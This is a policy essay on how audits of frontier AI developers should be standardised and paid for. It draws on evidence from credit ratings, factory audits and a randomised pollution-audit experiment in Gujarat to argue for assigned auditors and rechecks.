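The case for a split is stronger for AI than the UL example suggests. UL wrote standards for other companies' products, whereas a developer that writes the framework for its own audit is like a dishwasher manufacturer that sets its own limit on electricity use.

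### Compliance audits and adequacy assessments

Professional AI evaluators report that they rarely have a fixed standard to work from. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says that she helps the client define what counts as good "a hundred percent of the time". Shea Brown of the assurance firm BABL AI says there are no hard standards for what counts as sufficient testing. Fathom promotes independent assessment of AI, and its interviewees sell services in this market, so they have an interest in a larger and better organised profession. But it isn't obviously in their interest to admit that their results are hard to compare. Most of their examples concern businesses that deploy AI, whereas a frontier developer at least has a written framework before the audit begins.

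A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what its framework or the law requires. Suppose a developer measures how often its models give useful help with a dangerous biological task. Its framework requires extra safeguards for any model that succeeds in at least 20% of trials, and a new model succeeds in 26%. The developer raises the threshold to 35% with its board's approval, publishes the new text, and then releases the model without the extra safeguards.

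An auditor arrives six months later and compares the release with the framework in force on that day. The auditor correctly passes the developer, because the model's 26% is below the 35% threshold and the developer followed its own procedure for amendments.

An adequacy assessment would examine whether releasing that model without the safeguards was safe enough, whatever the framework required. The developer may have discovered that the trials were much easier than the real task, so the old threshold was too cautious, or it may have wanted to avoid a delay. A compliance audit would give the same result in both cases.

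Compliance audits are still useful. They can catch a developer that skipped a test, misreported a score or released a model above its own threshold, and these failures may be more common than convenient amendments. The audits also leave less room for argument. But they favour developers that promise little, because ambitious commitments give a company more ways to fail than vague intentions do. A scheme that relied entirely on compliance audits could therefore encourage weaker frameworks.

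Some changes to the procedure would make the 35% threshold harder to exploit. The auditor could report the result under both versions of the framework, so readers would learn that the model had exceeded the old limit. A scheme could also borrow from the UK's rule on amendments and let a looser threshold take effect only after an outside body had approved it. A simpler rule would bar the developer from applying a new threshold to any model it had already tested.

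Adequacy assessments have a different weakness. An audit needs specified requirements, and "safe enough" is hardly one. Two competent assessors might disagree about the 26% model, so a developer could look for one who shared its view. But an adequacy assessor can also look for dangers that the framework leaves out. In the plastics case, this would have meant hitting the elbows even though UL's standard did not require it.

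Fromer's advice about flexible standards fits adequacy assessments well. Nobody can write down every consideration in advance, so the assessor's published reasons have to serve much of the purpose of a detailed rule. After several assessments, those reasons might also provide material for a more precise standard.

### Outside standards for AI

Several organisations have published documents that an auditor could use instead of a developer's framework, or alongside it. They were written for different purposes, and none sets a numerical limit on catastrophic risk as ENERGY STAR does for a dishwasher's electricity use.

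ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation manages its AI work. It requires a company to have a process for assessing risks, examine the possible effects of its systems on people and society, carry out internal audits, and correct the problems it finds. A certificate covers this management system, not any model. An auditor could fail a developer that had no risk assessment or ignored its own procedures, but a developer with excellent procedures could accept a large risk and still keep its certificate.

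The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. Developers that sign it must consider four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also write a framework and assess whether it is adequate and whether they have followed it. An auditor could therefore fail a developer for leaving out one of the four risks, which would be impossible if the developer's own list were the only standard. But each developer proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

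AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also works on insurance for AI agents. The standard applies to agents that businesses use, and covers matters such as security, data protection, reliability and harmful outputs. It includes technical tests, so an auditor could fail an agent that leaked customer data under attack. This makes it closer to product certification than ISO/IEC 42001 is. It was not designed to judge whether a frontier developer protects an unreleased model from theft or should have trained the model at all. The startup has some reason to want a demanding standard, since accidents cost insurers money, but it also gains when more companies seek certification.

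NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in 2023, is voluntary guidance on governing, identifying, measuring and responding to AI risks. It leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. An auditor could compare a developer's practices with the guidance, but would have little basis for formally failing the developer unless a contract or law made parts of it mandatory. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also evaluates models and works on testing methods. Better methods would help auditors measure figures like the 26% in the earlier example more reliably, but someone would still have to decide whether 26% was too high.

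| Text | What an auditor could fail | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own framework | A broken commitment | A weak commitment that the developer kept |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A missing or neglected management process | A dangerous model from a well-organised company |
| EU Code of Practice | A missing risk, assessment or justification | A high level of risk, if the assessor accepts the developer's criteria |
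| AIUC-1 | An agent without the required controls, or one that fails its tests | Poor decisions about models outside the scope of the certificate |
| NIST's framework | Little, unless a contract or law makes it binding | Any level of risk that the organisation chooses to tolerate |

The EU Code seems the most useful of these for a frontier audit because it deals directly with catastrophic risks and separates whether a framework is adequate from whether the developer follows it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could be a helpful addition, but customers would be wrong to take it as evidence that a model is safe. Fromer describes a similar mistake among shoppers, some of whom think the organic label means that food contains no pesticide residues, when the standard governs only how farmers and processors produce it.

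### The case for frameworks written by developers

Developers have some good reasons to write their own frameworks. They know what their unreleased models can do, which safeguards have failed in testing and which measurements are misleading. An outside committee would probably learn these things late, and might have to recruit its experts from the same companies.

Fixed rules may also go out of date even faster in AI than they did for organic food. Fathom points out that a system that passed an evaluation last month may behave differently after an update, and that agents can face so many situations that evaluators struggle to design a repeatable test. If a legislature had fixed a list of tests a few years ago, developers would probably now have to run some that every leading model passes or that no longer measure anything important. A bad threshold might also do harm if developers treated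 it as proof of safety and stopped looking for other problems.

These are strong arguments for letting developers propose the tests and thresholds, but weaker ones for giving them the final word. Under the UK's procedure for certification marks, the owner drafts the regulations and the registrar decides whether to approve them. An AI scheme could work similarly. An outside body would list the risks that every framework must address and the evidence it must contain, and the developer would propose the thresholds and defend them. The developer could still revise a threshold quickly when it learned something new, but it would have to justify the change to someone with the power to refuse it.

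The reviewing body would need extensive technical knowledge. Fromer sees the same problem with trademark examiners, who are rarely experts in the products that certifiers assess, and suggests that examiners invite comments from experts. Public comment would help less with AI when the evidence for a threshold is confidential or describes how to do something dangerous. In those cases the reviewing body would need its own experts with access to the evidence, and the public might see only a summary of their reasons.

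## How payment by the audited company affects what auditors report

Even a precise standard does little if the auditor softens its report. Under the client-pays model, a developer can get a softer report without bribing or threatening anyone, because the auditor knows that the company it criticises will decide whether to hire it again. Frontier AI could easily end up with this model. According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, developers would typically select and pay their certifiers under the leading proposals for private oversight.

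### When leniency pays

A company that selects its auditor can influence the result. Before the audit, it can ask several firms how they would treat a difficult question and hire the one with the most convenient answer. If a problem comes up during the audit, it can hint that the auditor could lose the contract, and after a critical report it can switch firms. Accountants call the search for a more agreeable auditor "opinion shopping." According to *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, auditor dismissals are more likely to involve opinion shopping when they come late in the reporting period and when auditors compete strongly for clients. Competition between AI auditors would give developers more firms to choose from when looking for a favorable opinion, although supporters of private AI oversight expect it to raise standards.

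An auditor that finds a serious problem has to weigh the risk of losing the client against the risk of being caught. In purely financial terms, leniency pays when:

(fall in the chance of retention after a critical report) × (value of the client) > (chance of exposure) × (loss if exposed)

Suppose, for illustration, that an auditor finds a problem at a developer whose business is worth $5 million to the auditor in future profits. The auditor expects a 90% chance of keeping the developer as a client after a favourable report and a 50% chance after a critical one, so a critical report costs it 40% of $5 million, or $2 million, on average. If it hides the problem, there is a 5% chance that somebody finds out, which would cost it $20 million in lost clients, damages and penalties. The expected cost of hiding the problem is therefore $1 million, half the expected cost of reporting it.

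The two sides are equal, at $2 million each, when the chance of exposure reaches 10%. Doubling the loss from exposure to $40 million instead would also make them equal, as would halving the fall in retention from 40 percentage points to 20. The fee matters mainly because the developer can take it away. If the developer had to keep the same auditor whatever the report said, the left side would be zero, even if the developer paid the whole bill.

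Some auditors will resist the pressure that the condition describes, and many would report a dangerous model even if they would lose the client. But a scheme that depends on auditors resisting this pressure will tend to reward less scrupulous auditors, since they keep more of their clients.

### Auditors with only a few possible clients

Few companies train frontier models, which makes the problem worse. An accounting firm with 400 similar clients loses 0.25% of its business when one leaves, but an auditor with only three clients, all frontier developers, loses a third and may have to let go of specialists it can't easily replace. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns that many AI assessors are small and could become financially dependent on the companies they assess, particularly if most of their work comes from a single developer.

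Having few clients also reduces what the auditor can lose through exposure. If three developers are each worth $5 million, the auditor has at most $15 million of business to lose. Leaving aside fines and damages, leniency now pays until the chance of exposure reaches about 13%, instead of 10%. But the other two developers might not object to a lenient auditor. If they both stayed, exposure would cost the auditor at most $5 million, and leniency would pay until the chance of exposure reached 40%.

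A shortage of qualified auditors would help somewhat. A developer that needs an audit by law and can find only two firms able to do it has less power to threaten either of them. This protection disappears if the audit is voluntary, because the developer can respond to a critical auditor by going without an audit.

Choosing large audit firms with many other clients may not protect against pressure from the companies they audit. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), a review of how accounting firms lose their objectivity, describes the evidence that larger firms resist pressure better as inconclusive. One likely reason is that a partner's career can depend on a single account even when the firm's survival does not.

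### The price of a critical report

Research on US company audits suggests that auditors who criticize their clients attract less business. Auditors of larger listed companies must report serious weaknesses in the internal controls meant to prevent accounting errors. In *Don't make me look bad*, Cowle and Rowe (2019) found that each additional adverse report of this kind issued by a local audit office was associated with 2.2% lower growth in clients and 6.1% lower growth in fees over the next year. They excluded clients that left after receiving an adverse report, so the results concern the office's appeal to other companies.

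The slowdown lasted two years and was greater when the criticised client was large. Clients that left the more critical offices also tended to move to less critical ones. These are correlations, and offices that issue many adverse reports may differ in other ways. But they suggest that the condition above understates what an auditor stands to lose by reporting honestly, because criticising one client can put off others. Frontier developers watch each other closely, so they would probably hear about a strict auditor sooner than most companies would.

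Individual auditors also seem to suffer professionally for criticising clients. *When Reporting Internal Control Problems Costs Audit Partners* (Bakke and Rowe, 2026) reports that partners who issue adverse opinions are more likely to be reassigned and tend to end up with lower-fee, less prestigious clients. The effect appears stronger when the criticised client is economically important and when the audit firm is outside the Big Four. A specialist AI audit firm would probably meet both conditions with every client.

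### Bond ratings after issuers began to pay

The best-known natural experiment on the effect of who pays comes from credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Moody's began charging bond issuers four years before Standard & Poor's (S&P), which charged investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

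S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before it switched, but the difference disappeared afterwards. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, or $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, so a general improvement in companies' finances can't explain the change. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

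Some of the higher ratings may instead have been more accurate, because an issuer that pays an agency may also give it more private information. There is some evidence that issuer-paid agencies became better at predicting defaults after the switch.

According to *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, credit rating agencies in India gave ratings about 0.3 notches higher to issuers that also bought other services from them. Those issuers then defaulted more often than others with the same rating. Better information about these clients seems a less likely explanation, because the default rates should then have been about the same. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen (2023), in *Rating Agency Fees*, found that public borrowers in Texas that paid higher fees than expected received better ratings, after allowing for credit risk and complexity.

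Newer evidence suggests the problem has continued since the scandals it caused. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, studied loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's credit rating falls. The increases come in steps, so some downgrades don't raise the rate. Under a 2005 loan to Disney, for example, a downgrade from A+ to A would not have changed the interest rate, but a further downgrade to A- would have cost up to about $225,000 a year.

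An impartial agency would ignore these steps. But when a downgrade would have cost the client one standard deviation more, the agencies were 0.67 percentage points less likely to issue it in a given quarter, a 26% reduction from the average rate. They were especially reluctant to downgrade when their own rating determined the interest rate and the client was potentially more profitable to them. The pattern also held after a collapse in commodity prices, when the affected companies could hardly have hidden their difficulties.

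S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis and renewed their commitments to impartial ratings, but Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the settlements weakened the effect. They also found that the banks making the loans charged extra for the conflict of interest, while investors who bought the loans later did so to a lesser extent. A customer reading a summary of an AI audit is probably more like the later investors, because they know little about how the auditor reached its conclusions.

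Defenders of issuer-paid ratings point out that the ratings still contain useful information. The Progressive Policy Institute notes that even in the 2008–09 crisis, lower-rated mortgage securities defaulted more often than higher-rated ones. However, ratings can rank borrowers correctly and still be too generous to most of them. This would matter less to an investor choosing between two bonds than to a regulator asking whether a developer's safeguards are good enough.

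Taking payment from investors does not guarantee better ratings either. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones with issuer-paid competitors and found that neither model was stricter or more accurate overall. S&P was stricter than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient. *Conflicts of interest in subscriber-paid credit ratings* (2024) presents evidence that Egan-Jones inflated ratings to please institutional subscribers, which could then buy riskier bonds with higher expected returns. The payer's interests therefore matter, and a payer other than the audited company may also want a favorable report.

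### Factory audits paid for by suppliers

Audits of working conditions resemble AI audits more closely, because the auditor visits an organisation and looks for failures to meet a code of conduct. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, carried out by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The factory or its agent paid for some of the audits, and the brand buying the goods paid for others.

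Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid, an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5. The analysis compared audits of the same factory over time, so permanent differences between factories can't explain the gap. But the payer was not chosen at random. Brands usually decided, and although the auditing company's staff said the choice did not depend on a factory's record, something else could have influenced both the choice and the audit results. An experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, described in the next section, avoids this weakness by randomly assigning industrial plants to different audit arrangements.

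The 8% figure may understate the effect for AI developers. It concerned fairly concrete yes-or-no questions, such as whether an emergency exit was blocked, and an auditor has more room to be generous when judging whether safeguards are "appropriate". The brands also nearly always decided which factories to audit, so a factory that paid had less control than a developer that both pays and chooses its auditor.

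Counting violations also gives them all equal weight. Short and colleagues mention a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012, weeks before a fire killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. An average doesn't show whether the missing 8% consists of trivial violations or locked exits. Auditors have told Human Rights Watch that clients asked them to delete findings from reports, or to pass on the more serious ones orally or in separate emails, which suggests that the omissions are not always trivial.

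### Bias without dishonest intent

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues think auditors rarely make a conscious choice between honesty and money. They describe a process of "moral seduction", in which auditors gradually come to see things as their clients do while sincerely believing that they remain objective.

An auditor can start by accepting a questionable accounting practice one year, then allow a slightly worse one the next because objecting would mean admitting the earlier decision was wrong. After a few years, the auditor may be helping to cover up a clear violation. An AI auditor might similarly accept a safety test that the developer cut short to meet a deadline, then find it awkward to object when the developer skips the test for the next model. Objecting would almost certainly lose the auditor the client right away, while any punishment for leniency would come much later, if at all.

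Moore, Tetlock and colleagues concede that the evidence on whether hiring and firing decisions harm audit quality is only indirect. Nelson argued that reformers should trust the profession and collect more data first. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier than reform.

In an experiment reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors at a Big Four firm. Half read that the company in each case had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The gap appeared even though no money was at stake and nobody had to justify an answer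 to a client. The auditors also had reason to be careful, since they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed after auditing Enron, and the consent form mentioned auditor bias.

In a second experiment, members of the public advised either the buyer or the seller of a fictional company. Each adviser then gave a private estimate of the company's value, with a bonus for coming close to the $14 million that a panel of professors had settled on. The sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. Some advisers were paid a flat fee, while others' pay depended on the sale price or on winning more business from their client. Even those on a flat fee favoured their own side, and the form of payment made no significant difference to the bias, though with only 56 advisers the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

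Advisers also overestimated their own accuracy. In a third experiment, 57% bet that their private estimates were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

Tougher penalties for AI auditors may therefore do less than the financial condition suggests, because an auditor who doesn't notice the bias won't weigh the risk of exposure. A flat fee may not be enough either if the auditor still thinks of the developer as its client. Penalties could still encourage an audit firm to have colleagues from outside the client relationship check its work, but this helps only if the firm listens to them. Arthur Andersen had an internal group for this purpose, and senior management overruled its recommendations on Enron.

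### How far the evidence applies to AI

All of this evidence comes from other industries, and there do not seem to be comparable studies of AI auditors yet. Payment by the developer probably also leads AI auditors to report fewer problems, since the effect appears in several very different markets. But the size of the effect can't be applied to AI audits, so the 8% figure can't be used to predict how many fewer problems a developer-paid auditor will report.

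The effect may be smaller in AI. Some assessors are non-profits with philanthropic funding, and many of their staff chose the work because they worry about the risks. Journalists and researchers also watch frontier developers more closely than they do most garment factories. But AI auditors have fewer possible clients and vaguer standards, both of which make leniency easier.

Sustainability ratings may be a closer comparison to AI audits than bond ratings are because, like AI audits, they use loose criteria and have no equivalent of a default to show who was right. The investment firm Mirova summarises a study of sustainability-rating companies that credit-rating agencies bought. After the purchases, the agencies' existing credit-rating clients received better sustainability ratings, and among those clients higher ratings predicted higher greenhouse-gas emissions later. The study could not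 fully rule out other explanations.

### The reply that reputation keeps auditors honest

The usual defence of client-pays audits is that a sensible auditor won't risk its reputation for one client, because no company will want to buy its reports if the public stops believing them. *Rating Agencies*, by Cole and Cooley, develops this argument formally for credit ratings. In its model, reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments even when issuers pay, although issuers can still bias what the public sees by withholding unfavourable ratings.

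Japan provides some of the best evidence for this view, because lawsuits against auditors were too rare there to explain much of what happened. In 2006, the financial regulator suspended ChuoAoyama, one of the country's largest audit firms, which had audited the cosmetics company Kanebo during a massive accounting fraud. The suspension lasted two months. According to *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012), about a quarter of the firm's clients then left, particularly larger companies and those with more opportunities for growth. *Stock market reactions to audit failure in Japan* (Numata and Takeda, 2010) found that news of the poor audits also reduced the share prices of the firm's other clients. Some companies may have left because a suspended firm couldn't do their audits, but the fall in share prices suggests that investors cared about the auditor's reputation.

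Damage to its reputation also contributed to the end of Arthur Andersen, but only after a series of failures. Before Enron collapsed, Andersen had audited Waste Management, which overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years. That scandal evidently did not lead the firm to audit Enron properly.

*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) models rating agencies and finds that reputation disciplines them only under certain conditions. In practice, failures have to be visible, traceable to the auditor, and frequent enough to distinguish good auditors from bad ones. The auditor also needs many clients, so that its future business is worth more than any one of them. The Kanebo case met these conditions reasonably well. The fraud became public, ChuoAoyama had approved the accounts, and the firm had many other clients to lose.

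Clients also have to want a strict auditor. The companies that left ChuoAoyama presumably wanted investors to trust their accounts, but those in Cowle and Rowe's study avoided auditors who had done their job well and publicly reported the problems they found. Many companies may prefer an auditor that is widely respected but has never criticised them.

### Catastrophic risks and the limits of reputation

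Unlike bond defaults, many AI safety failures are not public. A developer might leave a model poorly protected against theft for years without anyone stealing it, or without anyone noticing the theft. The model in the earlier example gave useful help in 26% of trials of a dangerous biological task. If the developer released it without extra safeguards and nobody misused it, the auditor who approved the release would look as competent as one who had insisted on the safeguards. Failures can stay hidden for years even in a physical product, as when a French manufacturer filled breast implants with unapproved silicone.

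If a disaster did happen, it might be hard to trace, because investigators would have to show that an attacker had used a particular model and that the model had made a difference. The auditor could then argue that the danger lay outside the agreed scope, that the developer had changed the model since the audit, or that the framework had allowed the release, and a compliance auditor might be right.

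The greatest difficulty is probably that catastrophes are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one developer's safeguards leave a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year and another's leave a 1% chance. The safer developer has about a 99% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, and the other has about a 90% chance. The public can therefore learn very little from a decade without a catastrophe about which developer's auditor was lenient, even though one developer is ten times as dangerous as the other.

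The severity of a catastrophe doesn't make up for its rarity, because an auditor can't lose more than it has. If a disaster would cause $50 billion of damage but the audit firm is worth $20 million, the firm considers only the $20 million it could lose. Auditors in a new field also have little reputation to protect, so their incentive to be careful may be weakest in the years when developers and governments are setting up the first schemes.

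Reputation could work better if it depended on smaller and more frequent failures. Outsiders might learn that a developer misreported a test score, ignored its own threshold or gave the auditor incomplete documents, and ask why the auditor had missed it. Rechecking audits could reveal these failures without a leak. In the $5 million example, leniency stopped being profitable when the chance of exposure reached 10%. If someone else rechecked one audit in five and detected leniency half the time, the rechecks alone would create a 10% chance of exposure, even without a catastrophe.

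## Ways to choose and pay an auditor

Rechecking audits makes leniency riskier for the auditor. A scheme can also make leniency less rewarding by limiting the developer's power to replace an auditor that criticises it. The main proposals differ in who selects the auditor and who pays.

| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Client-pays audit with a fixed fee | The developer | The developer |
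| Random assignment with a central fund | A lottery | The fund |
| Assignment by a public body | A regulator or board | Usually the audited company |
| Levy or pooled fund | The fund's managers | Developers jointly, perhaps with governments or donors |
| Insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premiums |
| Competing licensed verifiers | The developer, from an approved list | The developer |

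### A fixed fee from the developer

The smallest reform lets the developer keep choosing and paying its auditor but bans fees that depend on the result. The developer and auditor agree a price before the work starts, and the developer owes it whatever the auditor finds. Some current proposals would also let developers choose their auditors. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, OpenAI proposes that each developer hire its own third-party auditor and that a government centre set the audit method.

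In the earlier example, reporting a serious problem cost the auditor $2 million in future profits on average. If the developer had also promised a $500,000 bonus for a favourable report, reporting the problem would have cost $2.5 million. Banning the bonus removes the extra $500,000, but the developer can still hire someone else next year. The auditor would therefore still lose $2 million on average by reporting the problem, twice the $1 million it expects to lose through exposure.

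The laboratory evidence on flat fees is limited but not encouraging. In the experiment by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, advisers on a flat fee still favoured their own side. A ban on result-dependent fees has few drawbacks and is hard to object to, so a scheme should probably include one. A contract that the developer could not cancel for several years would help more, at least until renewal approached.

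### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence for a different way to choose and pay auditors comes from a two-year experiment with pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran the experiment with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit from a firm that they hired and paid. Its written rules were strict, and an auditor could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest audit of a textile mill, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

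The researchers randomly moved about half of the plants to a new system with four changes:

- A lottery assigned each plant an auditor, which the plant had to use.
- A central pool of money, raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. This covered the cost of the work and left a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. A repeat of this kind is called a back-check.
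- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system, which showed how inaccurate the old audits were. For particles in the air, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, but 59% of the back-checks were above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

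The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the plants in the new one, so it is unlikely that the new system had simply attracted more honest auditors. The new system did not end false reporting, however, and auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations at plants in the new system, mainly because of cleaner waste water. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this figure, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

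The reductions came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was just above the limit. A truthful audit might likewise change an AI developer's behaviour only if somebody was likely to act on the findings.

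### Which of the four changes mattered

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them and the sample was too small to test them separately. Some of the changes would probably not have worked alone. Without back-checks, an auditor could have taken the higher fee and continued to invent readings. If plants had still chosen their auditors, those known for leniency would have kept getting business even with back-checks. Random assignment at the old price would have left auditors without enough money to do the measurements.

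The accuracy bonus started a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation. This suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so another change at the start of that year could explain the rise.

The higher fee alone seems an unlikely explanation. The researchers estimate that auditors who started measuring properly spent about 26,000 rupees more on each plant and received about 21,000 more, so many of them gained little or nothing from the higher fee.

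The blog gulzar05 (2015) called the old system a straw man and asked whether anyone needed a long and expensive experiment to learn that independent auditors are more reliable than auditors chosen and paid by the plants. It added that some Indian states already used randomly assigned audits for small engineering works, such as school buildings. The straw man criticism is a fair reason not to expect an 80% improvement in AI, because auditors who invent data have more room to improve than AI auditors who do the tests and then interpret them generously. But the experiment measured two things that common sense could not, how often the auditors lied and whether the plants cleaned up once the auditors stopped lying.

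An AI audit would also be harder to back-check. A college can measure the same pollutant at the same chimney ten days later and should get a similar figure. An AI developer may have updated its model in that time, and two honest assessors can disagree about whether its safeguards are adequate. Back-checks would work best on the factual parts of an audit, such as whether the developer ran a test and what score the model got. The auditor would need to keep its evidence, and the developer would need to keep the version of the model that the auditor examined.

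### What happened to the reform

Gujarat adopted much of the new system. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, the regulator approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012 and issued the revised scheme in January 2015, with random assignment of auditors, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that software has assigned the auditors since March 2015, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can choose who audits which plant.

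In the permanent scheme, unlike the experiment, plants pay a fixed fee for their audits. Duflo and colleagues paid for theirs with money raised for the study, but a permanent scheme needs a lasting source of funds. If the lottery works, the plant's money should matter much less, since the plant can neither choose the auditor nor bargain over the fee. J-PAL and 3ie describe the reform's adoption but give no new figures on false reports, so it's unclear whether the statewide version works as well as the experiment did.

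3ie also explains why the reform was politically possible. The regulator had taken part in the study from the start, and even the plants and auditors agreed that the old system wasn't working. AI developers may be less willing to give up choosing their auditors, because nobody has yet shown that the audits they buy are unreliable.

India's national Environment Audit Rules, issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025), later required a "random assignment method" for matching auditors to projects. But they leave audit fees to later guidelines and do not require back-checks of a random sample. A country could therefore end up with random assignment but without the fee and back-checks that made it useful in Gujarat. The rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's tasks, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment unless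 these are separate, voluntary audits. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises the rules for gaps in transparency and in who has authority over what.

### Assignment and back-checks in the numerical example

The $5 million example shows how the main parts of the Gujarat reform might affect an AI auditor. As before, the auditor has a 5% chance of exposure without back-checks and would lose $20 million if exposed. A back-check detects leniency half the time. Under random assignment, the developer has no say in whether the auditor gets more work, so a lenient report brings the auditor no extra business.

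| Arrangement | Gain from leniency | Expected cost of leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses, no back-checks | $2 million | $1 million |
| Developer chooses, one audit in five back-checked | $2 million | $2.9 million |
| Developer chooses, two audits in five back-checked | $2 million | $4.8 million |
| Random assignment, no back-checks | $0 | $1 million |
| Random assignment, one audit in five back-checked | $0 | $2.9 million |

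Back-checks seem sufficient here only because the auditor has $20 million to lose. The auditor with three clients could lose as little as $5 million if the other two developers didn't mind its leniency. With one audit in five back-checked, its expected loss from leniency would then be only about $700,000, well below the $2 million gain. The scheme would have to back-check about three audits in four to make leniency unprofitable. Random assignment would remove the $2 million gain however small the auditor was.

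Assignment and back-checks work better together, because assignment alone still leaves room for bribes, or for legal favours such as a well-paid job at the developer the next year. In the table's example, a favour worth more than $1 million would buy leniency without back-checks, and back-checking one audit in five would raise that threshold to $2.9 million.

### A public body assigns the auditor

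After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress considered having credit rating agencies assigned to issuers. The agencies had already accepted a milder reform. Under a 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general, which Duflo and colleagues mention, they had to charge for ratings up front, but issuers still chose the agency.

Senator Al Franken wanted a government body to choose which credit rating agency gave the initial rating to a structured finance product, a security backed by a pool of mortgages or other loans. Congress did not order this directly but, in Section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea first. According to the SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings*, the study covered systems in which a public or private utility or a self-regulatory organisation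 would assign the agency.

The legal reference site PolicyRisk summarizes the law as requiring the SEC, after the study, to write rules that would stop issuers from picking the agency for the initial rating. But Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) points to an exception that let the SEC reject Franken's system if it decided that an alternative would be better.

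The SEC's staff reported in December 2012. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, the staff compared an assignment system with changes to an existing SEC programme and with other ways of paying agencies, then recommended a roundtable where supporters and critics could discuss the findings. The SEC did not create the assignment system.

The staff had several doubts about it. An issuer that disliked the assigned agency's rating could still hire a second agency and show investors both results, so shopping for ratings might continue. Some agencies might refuse to take part, and even if most joined, the market might change little. Nobody tried the system, so these predictions are untested, but the one about second ratings seems right. The SEC could also comply with the law by continuing to study the question, which made it easy to avoid a difficult decision.

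Instead, the agencies got more supervision. The Structured Finance Association (2021), an industry group, lists yearly examinations, stronger sanctions and new disclosure duties among the Dodd-Frank changes, and argues that these have reduced the conflicts of interest. Its members have an interest in that conclusion, and Herpfer and Maturana's research on corporate ratings gives some reason to doubt it. They found that agencies were still reluctant to issue downgrades that would cost their clients money.

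A law on AI audits could avoid both weaknesses. It could set a date for assignment to begin, instead of leaving the decision to a further study. It could also make the assigned audit the only one that satisfies the legal requirement. A developer could still buy a second opinion, but couldn't use it to replace a critical report.

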